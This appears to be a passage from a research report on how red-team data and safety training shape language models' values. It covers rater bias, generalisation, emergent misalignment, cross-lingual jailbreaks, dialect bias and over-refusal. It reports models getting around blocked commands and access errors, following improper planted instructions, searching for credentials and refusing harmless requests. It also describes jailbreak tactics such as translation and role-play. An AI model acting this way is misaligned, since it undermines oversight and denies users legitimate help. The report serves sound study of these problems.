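The study can't support that conclusion. Nearly two-thirds of the workers didn't answer the survey, and about 50 people, or 15% of the team, wrote about 80% of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. Those 50 may have been nearly all white or much more mixed than the survey respondents. Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't link anyone's demographic details to their attacks.

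The pay also affected what people wrote. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so they had a reason to work quickly. Some reused a template that asked for a term that insulted a particular group and started with a particular letter, changing only the group and the letter. A count of attacks about racism would therefore partly measure how easily people could mass-produce them.

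People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated how successful the attacker had been. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to success or failure. This suggests that the choices used to train the preference model would also have varied from person to person, although choosing between two replies may be easier than rating success.

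The reviewers labelled the attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and nonviolent unethical behaviour such as lying. Self-harm and child abuse were among the less common. "Other" was also common, so many attacks did not fit the list of 20 labels.

Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, though their training had included Python. A worker could have asked for a program to knock a website offline, but the instructions didn't suggest it. Anthropic's staff found another gap in informal tests. They could get harmful replies by asking a model to play a malicious character, an attack missing from the released data. An outsider could have used the topics to make a decent guess about where the preference model had many examples and where it had few, but the survey would have been little help.

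### An audit of the released data

Anthropic published comparisons like these, along with others about helpfulness, as the Helpful and Harmless dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers have used it to train more than 200 models. Choices by a small group of American crowdworkers may therefore have affected many models whose developers never hired them.

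Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had preferred as less harmful. They found that:

- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the harm and gave advice
- 44.5% were unhelpful, such as nonsense, a repetition of the question or a request for more information
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse

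One annotator labeled each reply, and the categories are rather strict. For example, a request for more information can be a sensible response to a vague question. But even a generous reading would leave a large share of harmful replies. A worker who had to choose between two racist jokes could only choose the milder one. This may not have mattered much for Anthropic's preference model, which only needed to learn to score the milder joke higher. It matters more when a developer trains a model to imitate the preferred replies.

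Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models on the data. They chose models with little safety training so that any new refusals would probably come from the dataset. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred replies, then to favour them over the rejected ones. The table compares versions trained only on the helpful half with versions trained on the whole dataset.

| Model | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
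|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% → 61.2% | 0.1% → 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% → 44.2% | 0.1% → 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% → 62.5% | 0.1% → 26.0% |

The red-team data clearly changed the models, and much of the change was over-refusal, which varied by group. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those about older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team half of the data, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpful half. The models may have learned to treat some groups' names as signs of danger.

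To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues removed every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms and retrained the models. GPT-2 Large's refusals of safe requests fell from 33.7% to 23.2%, which supports the explanation. But its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 61.2% to 49.2%, so part of the first drop may reflect weaker safety training. Pythia's refusals of safe requests rose slightly.

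These are small models, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the percentages wouldn't apply to a current chatbot. The direction of the error is still useful. A reader who knew that the red team had concentrated on racism might predict that the trained model would be careful about race. They would be right in a sense, but some of that care would consist of refusing harmless questions about Black people.

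### Training models on different groups' ratings

Ganguli and colleagues had only one red team, so they couldn't compare the model it produced with one from a different team. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison, with separate models trained on ratings from different groups. However, only the raters differed, since everyone judged replies from the same pool and nobody wrote new attacks.

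Each of 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated five replies on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The prompts were all about gender, and some came from Anthropic's 2022 red-team attacks. An "uncensored" model, one without the usual refusals, wrote the replies. It was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

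Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were about 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44% higher for Black participants than for white ones. As in DICES, people in the same group also disagreed with each other.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, giving each group the same number of ratings. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate preference model. DPO takes pairs of replies, one accepted and one rejected, and adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

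loss = −log σ(s(accepted) − s(rejected))

Here s is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write a reply than it was before training, and σ converts the difference between the two replies' values of s into a number between 0 and 1. At the start, both values are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If the accepted reply becomes twice as likely and the rejected reply becomes half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.22.

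OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each reply as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). The table gives the average differences across the seven models for the choice of raters and several technical choices.

| Choice | Trait | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
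| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-point | Toxicity | 0.044 lower |
| All ratings instead of the majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 lower |
| DPO instead of GRPO, another training method | Toxicity | 0.139 lower |

The effects of the raters' groups are statistically significant, which is evidence that who rates can affect how a model behaves. A difference of 0.049 means about five more replies in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. That is more than half of the 0.083 increase from training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness. By comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between women's and men's ratings.

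The choice of group detectably affected only the trait that the group had rated. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on political and ethnic groups' ratings of emotional awareness didn't differ significantly in toxicity. The two traits may still be linked, because training on everyone's toxicity ratings also made models more emotionally aware, by 0.068.

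### Why stricter raters can produce a higher-scoring model

Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. These results are compatible because DPO learns from which of two replies got the higher rating. If a group added one point to every rating, the order would stay the same and so would the trained model.

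But the scale stops at five. Suppose three people answer a question from someone whose partner has just left. One tells her to get over it, another offers a platitude, and the third asks how she is coping. A strict rater might give them 1, 2 and 4, ranking all three. A generous rater might give them 4, 5 and 5. A model could still learn from the generous ratings that the first answer is the worst, but not that the third is better than the second. Strict raters may therefore provide more useful contrasts.

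Another possible explanation is the judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal and white participants. Black participants might have preferred the model trained on their ratings if they had judged the results themselves. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time on 50 replies, which supports its general accuracy but doesn't show whose standard it shares. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and both may be partly right.

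### Keeping or discarding disagreement

Whether ratings were all kept or reduced to a majority vote affected toxicity more than twice as much as whether they came from women or men. Ali and colleagues think this is because disagreement among raters contains useful information, and their detailed results partly support that explanation.

Each reply had about three raters, who chose from five options. They disagreed on about 85% of replies, and when all three differed, the researchers broke the tie at random. It's not surprising, then, that using the majority vote reduced toxicity hardly more than using one rater's answer (0.158 versus 0.146). Requiring complete agreement reduced it by only 0.039, but that rule would have left about 260 of the 1,761 replies to train on.

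Keeping every rating also gives the model more training data than a majority vote does, which could explain some of the method's advantage but not all of it. Averaging the ratings leaves one label per reply, as the majority vote does, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. An average of 2, 4 and 5 still reflects all three opinions, whereas a majority vote that breaks the tie at random discards two of them.

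Outsiders seldom learn which method a developer used. Anthropic's paragraph on crowdworkers, for instance, doesn't explain how the company combines their choices.

These numbers may not apply to a current chatbot. Women and men might be most likely to disagree about prompts on gender, so the gap could be smaller for questions about bomb-making. It could also be larger for a harm that one group knows much better than another. Both countries are rich and Western, and conservatives and older people were underrepresented. The models were small and had lost most of their refusals before the experiment began, so a few thousand ratings could easily change their behavior. A frontier model also learns from written principles, automated graders and many other sources, which could outweigh a difference of this size. If the same group's preferences shaped those sources too, they could instead add to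 it.

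## Judging whether training reaches harms nobody tested

Suppose a developer trains a model on the earlier example's coded requests about hiding weight loss, and the model learns to respond with concern. It might have learned to respond this way to those terms, to eating disorders in general, or to anyone who seems to be concealing self-destructive behaviour. The developer's harm list would be the same in all three cases.

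If training changes behaviour only in the categories it covers, the list of red-teamed harms is a decent outline of the model's values, and readers can expect problems with harms missing from it. If training generalises, the model may behave well on harms nobody tested, so a gap in the list is much weaker evidence of a problem. Training can also generalise too far, for example if the model starts refusing to discuss any diet.

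"Untested" can mean that a developer never tested a harm, or tested it only against certain attackers, only in English or only in ordinary chat. Training could easily reach some of these cases and miss others.

### New attackers and new situations

The tests of GPT-6 Astra are good evidence that the effects of training can extend to new attackers. Half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. OpenAI gives one score for both halves, but we can calculate a minimum for the unfamiliar half. Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts in one biology test. Even if the 2.7% it failed on all came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra would still have refused 94.6% of that attacker's prompts.

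| Harm | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Astra's minimum against the unfamiliar attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Sol's scores look especially bad because the attacking models had instructions to get past earlier GPT models. Astra also did better than Sol against attackers that adapt over several messages. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. But the harms tested (biology, violence and hacking) were all on OpenAI's harm list, so these scores are only weak evidence about harms that weren't on it.

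OpenAI also built some tests after it finished training Astra. One involves Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent, Codex, in which a second model can block a risky command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did. In another test, the obstacle was part of the working environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol tried to work around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

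These tests didn't exist when OpenAI trained Astra, so the results are better evidence that its training generalises than most scores in a system card. But OpenAI had already penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and had trained Astra to apply the Model Spec to many realistic cases. Astra seems to have applied a general lesson about boundaries to new situations, though in one of them it still failed nearly a fifth of the time.

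The lesson carried over less well to GPT-6 Sol, a related model that OpenAI made with the same types of data and training. GPT-6 Sol improved only modestly over GPT-5.6 Sol on the warnings test. In the message-board test described earlier, it carried out the improper instructions in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra never carried them out.

Astra's improvement was uneven too. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73), but more flags for searching for credentials such as passwords. It also left OpenAI's planted targets alone, but sometimes failed to show restraint in the UK AISI test described earlier.

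### Training on one harm and testing another

The most direct way to find out whether safety training spreads to other harms is to leave a harm out of training and then test for it. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023.

They first trained the model to be helpful, with no safety training. They then made several safer versions, each trained on 500 helpful examples and 500 examples about harm. The harm examples covered many categories for the broad versions, including weapons, cybercrime and misinformation, but only harassment or only illegal acts for the narrow versions. The researchers removed any harassment examples that also involved weapons, and any examples of illegal acts that also involved misinformation. A larger model wrote the good answers by revising harmful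 ones to fit one of four constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty, virtue or obedience to humans.

Under every constitution, the narrow versions did significantly better than the helpful-only model on a general benchmark of harmful requests. They also did better on the categories the researchers had filtered out. A model trained to respond only to harassment was therefore less likely to help with some other harms.

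This is evidence that the training spread to untested harms, but the helpful-only model was an easy baseline to beat because it had no safety training. A model that had only learned to refuse anything unpleasant would also have improved on a benchmark of harmful requests. For a released model, it's more useful to know whether it behaves as well on untested harms as on tested ones. Del Pinal and colleagues also found that the constitutions ranked differently in the broad and narrow versions, so a method that works best on the tested harms may not spread best to others.

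*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* suggests how training might reach untested harms. This 2026 paper examines the internal activity of three models of similar size and separates a general signal for harm from the part specific to each category. The category-specific part could also make a model refuse, though its effect varied more between models. Training should spread to other harms if it mostly strengthens the link between the general signal and refusal, but less so if it mostly acts on the category-specific part. The paper doesn't establish which happens when a developer trains a commercial model.

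### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave worse in general. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after training models on insecure code, and researchers now call it emergent misalignment. In a typical experiment, researchers fine-tune a well-behaved model on bad examples from one narrow field, then ask it about unrelated subjects and score its answers.

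The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. None of the original model's answers counted as misaligned, but 40.7% did after training on risky financial data. Its score on a separate honesty test also fell, from 56.3% to 46.2%. A list of harms that included "bad financial advice" would have given a very poor picture of what that training changed.

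Even so, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varied across test questions. They could partly predict which answers would go wrong from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, so the bad examples alone don't determine where the damage appears.

The subject of the bad examples also affects how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. Why narrow training has such broad effects is still an open question, according to the paper. One popular explanation, which Del Pinal and colleagues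 favour, is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects one of them. On this view, a model that learns to give reckless financial advice becomes more like a reckless character, who would also be reckless about medicine.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests what happens when a company's customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on such data. The experiment produced 138 fine-tuned models, most trained on only 1,600 examples each. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Harmful and harmless requests still produced distinguishable internal activity, so the models seem to have kept their ability to recognise harm while becoming less likely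 to refuse.

These experiments show that training on one subject can change a model's behavior on others, but not that a developer's safety training spreads equally far. The researchers trained on one consistent kind of example, while a developer mixes many kinds, and harmful behavior may spread more easily than restraint. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, for instance, models trained on different people's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

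### Gaps between languages

The best-known limit on how far safety training spreads involves language. Developers have done much of this training in English, and in 2023 it carried over badly to languages with little text online, which researchers call low-resource languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into these languages, which raised the rate at which the requests got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when the user wasn't trying to attack the model.

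Training on human preferences seems to have widened this gap. *LSR* (2026), a paper on West African languages, cites research in which such training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

The gap has since narrowed a great deal for the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reran Deng and colleagues' MultiJail test on 13 models in ten languages. Across all the models, 24.5% of answers in low-resource languages were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in high-resource ones. The table shows the difference for seven of the models, and a positive number means that answers in low-resource languages were less safe.

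| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 (7.8B) | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |

Lee and colleagues write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro contradicts this. Even so, it would have been wrong to infer a large gap in GPT-5.2 from the GPT-4 results, and a small open model could still have a large gap.

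However, a small gap doesn't prove that English training spread to other languages, because developers knew about the problem and may have trained on those languages directly. MultiJail also uses translated requests, which can miss harms specific to a place. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that, in leading open models, prompts adapted to local culture exposed failures that translated prompts missed.

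Models can also appear more cautious in another language. Lee and colleagues wrote attacks about weapons, terrorism and crime in English and Korean, and harm scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean. When they removed the jailbreak tactics and asked directly, the difference became small for closed models and reversed for open ones. Much of the apparent caution may therefore be due to the tactics working less well in Korean.

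Changing the setting of a request sometimes mattered as much as changing its language. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to South Korea. Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with acquiring an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request for Incheon. These examples show that testing a request in one country can miss a failure in another, but they were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

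Researchers disagree about why the gaps arise. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that models often distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in lower-resource languages but fail to refuse the harmful ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that requests in these languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns associated with safety in English. Both could be true, since a model might recognise the harm without activating the patterns that lead it to refuse. The first paper has stronger evidence because it reused the harm signal from high-resource languages to make models safer in low-resource ones without retraining, while the second reports only correlations.

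If recognition spreads further than refusal, a model can recognize an untested request as harmful and still help with it. Its ability to label the request as harmful would then be weak evidence that it will refuse.

### Prejudice by name and by dialect

Sometimes training fixes a harm in its obvious form and misses a subtler form in the same language. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They measured how strongly the models associated each speaker with adjectives such as "lazy". According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), most of the models linked AAVE speakers to worse traits than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. Yet the same models were comparatively favourable when the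 researchers mentioned race explicitly. Larger models were no better, and training on human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert prejudice.

More recent models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. One experiment changed only the name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black names and 7.6 for Arab names.

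In the other experiment, he kept the content the same and changed the dialect. All 19 models rated the AAVE speaker as less hireable, by an average of 30.5 points. They were 77.4 points less likely to call the text professional. The professionalism result could partly reflect a convention that formal writing uses the standard dialect, but it's harder to excuse the 16 models that rated AAVE speakers as less intelligent.

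Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kinds of bias that auditors can most easily see, such as a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily". He didn't have access to the developers' training records, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. A reader who sees a good score for racial bias in hiring needs to know whether the test used names or dialect.

In another retest, Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models on judgments about tenants, neighbours and roommates. They found prejudice against both AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin, but the effects were small and only modestly larger than those produced by trivial differences such as liking red or blue. The models mostly associated Nigerian Standard English with fewer negative traits than the American standard, so the prejudice didn't extend to all Nigerian English. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers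 checked them, so the results may partly reflect how that model imitates Nigerian speech.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models and found that naming the dialect made the prejudice worse. Hofmann and colleagues had found the opposite when they named race. The labels "AAVE" and "Black" don't mean quite the same thing, which may explain some of the difference.

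The researchers also tried to remove the prejudice by fine-tuning models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores for traits such as intelligence and politeness. This reduced the bias on some traits when a model rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently when it compared two tweets side by side, even though the prejudice and the dialects were the same. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants needs it to compare them, so a good score on individual ratings could be misleading.

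### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training that spreads too far causes over-refusal. The first benchmarks for it, such as XSTest from 2023, contain harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a running Python program. A model that has learned to associate "kill" with danger may refuse to answer. The audit of Anthropic's early red-team data found the same kind of error with the names of ethnic and religious groups.

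Recent models do much better on these older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic tests as close to saturated, meaning that scores are too near the maximum to distinguish between models. On a harder test, OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 still failed to answer 23.6% of the prompts. A classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts before the model could finish a reply, and the model itself refused only 6.2%. The model therefore refused about 7.5% of the prompts that got past the classifier. This is the better figure for judging its values, although it doesn't show how the model would have handled the blocked prompts.

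The way researchers count refusals also matters. Across all the paper's prompts, searching for refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge that considered the full answers put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judge 11.5%, because Opus 5 tends to refuse in a conversational way. Counting phrases would have made the two models look much more different than they were.

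Over-refusal is still common near some heavily tested harms. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biology research prompts, where developers worry about weapons. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models, including DeepSeek V3.2, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts the researchers wrote as legitimate requests. Because models responded so differently to the same prompts, seeing "biological weapons" on a list of tested harms doesn't help much in predicting how a model will treat an ordinary biologist.

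The rate at which models refuse harmless requests can change quickly from one model to the next. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 8.3% of harmless biology requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%. The rate then rose to 3.6% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.2% for GPT-6 Luna, as both models became safer on dangerous requests. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

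Over-refusal can return on unfamiliar kinds of task. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), which uses harmless spoken requests that sound harmful, Gemini 2.5 refused an average of 66.2%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tests whether models will carry out instructions for a robot that looks after patients. The 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions, and most refused less than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so these rates can't be compared directly with those for text.

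Developers can reduce over-refusal without giving up safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI went from training models to decide whether to refuse a request to training them to keep their answers safe. In a controlled comparison, the new method kept or improved safety in every harm category and made the models more helpful. A model trained this way might tell a worried parent which household chemicals are dangerous to mix while leaving out how to make a weapon from them. So the way a developer trains against a harm affects how far refusals spread, and a list of red-teamed harms doesn't include the training method.

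### A rule of thumb

Training is more likely to cover an untested harm if requests about it are worded like the tested ones, are in the same language and involve the same kind of task. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

How closely a request's wording resembles the trained harms is a good guide to whether a model will refuse it, but a worse guide to whether the model should. Astra's results against unfamiliar attackers and the contrast between names and dialect both support this part of the rule. But similar wording also causes over-refusal, and the Mistral experiment suggests that some restraint spreads to harms that don't sound much like the trained ones.

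Whether an untested harm is in the **same language** as the tested ones matters a lot for small open models. For the leading closed models, the MultiJail results suggest that it now matters much less, at least for translated versions of well-known harms. It's safer to keep some doubt about whether training reaches harms that depend on local customs or slang.

There is fairly good evidence that training is more likely to reach an untested harm if it arises in the **same kind of task**. When Kondapally and colleagues changed only the task, much of the benefit of their training disappeared. But Astra stayed restrained in work situations that OpenAI invented after training, so training doesn't always fail on a new task.

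None of these studies varied all three in a single frontier model, so readers can use the rule to rank untested harms but not to estimate the odds for any of them. If a developer had trained a model on the coded diet terms in English chat, the safest guess would be that it also handles a new English slang term for the same behaviour. Readers should be less sure about the same request in Hausa, especially with a small open model. They should also be cautious about an agent asked to order a week's groceries with far too little food, since that request may not resemble a conversation about an eating disorder.

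## Ruling out other sources of the same behaviour

Suppose a developer's harm list includes eating disorders, and its released model responds with concern when someone hints at hiding weight loss. The match suggests red teaming produced the behaviour, but several other things could have. The model's pretraining data probably included advice from people in recovery. The developer's behaviour specification may include guidance to take care with vulnerable users. Raters judging only helpfulness may have liked kind answers. The system prompt may contain instructions to respond this way, or a law may require it.

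These sources tend to leave different traces, so a reader can sometimes rule one out.

### Pretraining data

A value that comes from pretraining should already be visible in the base model, before any fine-tuning. It should also survive when developers give different base models the same later training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found this pattern in preference models, which they call reward models. A preference model can inherit a language model's leanings because developers usually build it from an existing one.

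The researchers ask a preference model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. Earlier work had compared two preference models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

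The 2026 study covers 10 leading preference models and 54 versions of the question. It uses words that experts had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The difference was one of degree, with effect sizes of about 0.4. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama. The base models already had the same leanings before preference training.

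Christian and colleagues also trained their own preference models from Gemma and Llama, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Bringing them close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, which still left a gap between them and a third family, Qwen. Anthropic's 2022 preference model probably learned from fewer than 100,000 red-team comparisons, since most of the 17,739 attacks were short. The models and subjects were different, so this is only a rough guide.

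The mathematics of reinforcement learning helps explain why a starting model's leanings can last. Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from where it began. In the ideal case, training changes the odds between two replies, A and B, like this:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × (score of A − score of B))

The odds are the probability that the model writes A divided by the probability that it writes B. The scores come from the preference model, and β sets how much they count. Suppose the model starts four times as likely to write A, but the preference model scores B one point higher. With β = 1, the model is still about 1.5 times as likely to write A after training (4 × e⁻¹). Pretraining can therefore affect the result in two ways, through the old odds and through the preference model's inherited biases.

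One-word answers about love and freedom are very different from responses to a request for a bomb recipe, though. Christian and colleagues themselves think preference training works well for avoiding harmful content, and base models have no settled habit of refusing anything, so pretraining is a poor explanation for a firm refusal. It's a better explanation for the outlook behind a reply, such as whether the model urges someone with an eating disorder to lean on her family or stresses that the choice is hers.

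### Examples of ordinary helpfulness

Developers also collect sample answers and ratings with no particular harm in mind. A value learned from this material should appear during fine-tuning and extend to subjects outside any harm list.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested copies of models saved during training to find when values appear. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

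The choice of sample answers strongly affected the model's stance on immigration. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, neutrality rose by only 0.01 and support for immigration rose by 0.15. The sample answers leaned the same way, with 72.3% of the relevant ones in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. The people who made these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to have views on immigration.

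WildChat's answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to be neutral and quick to refuse. A model trained on them may have inherited caution that OpenAI had put into GPT-3.5, perhaps partly because of OpenAI's own red teaming. If so, comparing the model with its fine-tuner's harm list would be using the wrong company's list.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on preference data, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains the 2022 red team's choices. They report little or no change in values. Their abortion results fit that description, but on climate change, training on another dataset raised the probability of support by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 shift they treat as a real effect of Alpaca.

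Researchers suspected that preference data usually changes little because the two replies in a pair seldom take different positions. They tested this with 9,453 prompts, each paired with one reply supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive replies as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. SimPO, a related method, raised it by 0.15, and PPO, which uses a separate preference model, didn't raise it at all. So preference data can change values if the replies differ in values and the training method allows it. A red teamer who has to choose between two equally judgmental replies about dieting can't teach the model to be less judgmental, however well she understands the problem.

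These were small models, and the questions were about opinions, not dangerous requests. A team at Google DeepMind has since reported something similar for safety in much larger models. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning, using Google's usual mix of examples. The resulting models behaved much like the released versions on tests of harmful requests, over-refusal, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The team had expected the later training stages to matter more, and it doesn't claim the result applies to other companies' models.

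Identifying the stage at which Gemini acquired its behaviour doesn't show whose judgment the behaviour reflects. Google's mix of examples could include answers that staff wrote because of red-team findings, in which case the red team would have influenced the model through supervised fine-tuning. It's also hard to trace a trait to particular examples. Google DeepMind found that removing undesirable examples from the fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly. It is studying why for three traits, including a tendency to blackmail people in a highly contrived test.

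Ordinary helpfulness data is a weaker alternative explanation when the behaviour is refusal. In experiments by Chehbouni and colleagues, models hardly ever refused unsafe requests unless their training included the red-team half of Anthropic's data.

### The behaviour specification

OpenAI taught GPT-6 Astra to understand the Model Spec by having it work through many varied examples of how the principles apply in real situations. OpenAI says the aim is judgment that carries over to new situations.

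When Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution in January 2026, it described the text as the final authority on how Claude should behave and said all other training should be consistent with it. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations in which the text might be relevant, answers that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers. A model applying a written text can therefore supply the kind of comparison that crowdworkers supplied in 2022. Anthropic says it fine-tuned Claude Fable 5.1 towards the values in the constitution.

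On this evidence, someone could argue that a model's values now come mainly from these texts. A model can generate examples from a text far faster than a red team can write transcripts. The texts also cover behaviour that nobody would put on a harm list. For example, under the Model Spec, a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without asking the user to justify the business ethically. A red team looking for harmful behaviour would have little reason to report a model for lecturing the user about smoking. And a model that learns general principles should behave much the same whoever attacked it, so the red team's nationalities and professions would hardly matter.

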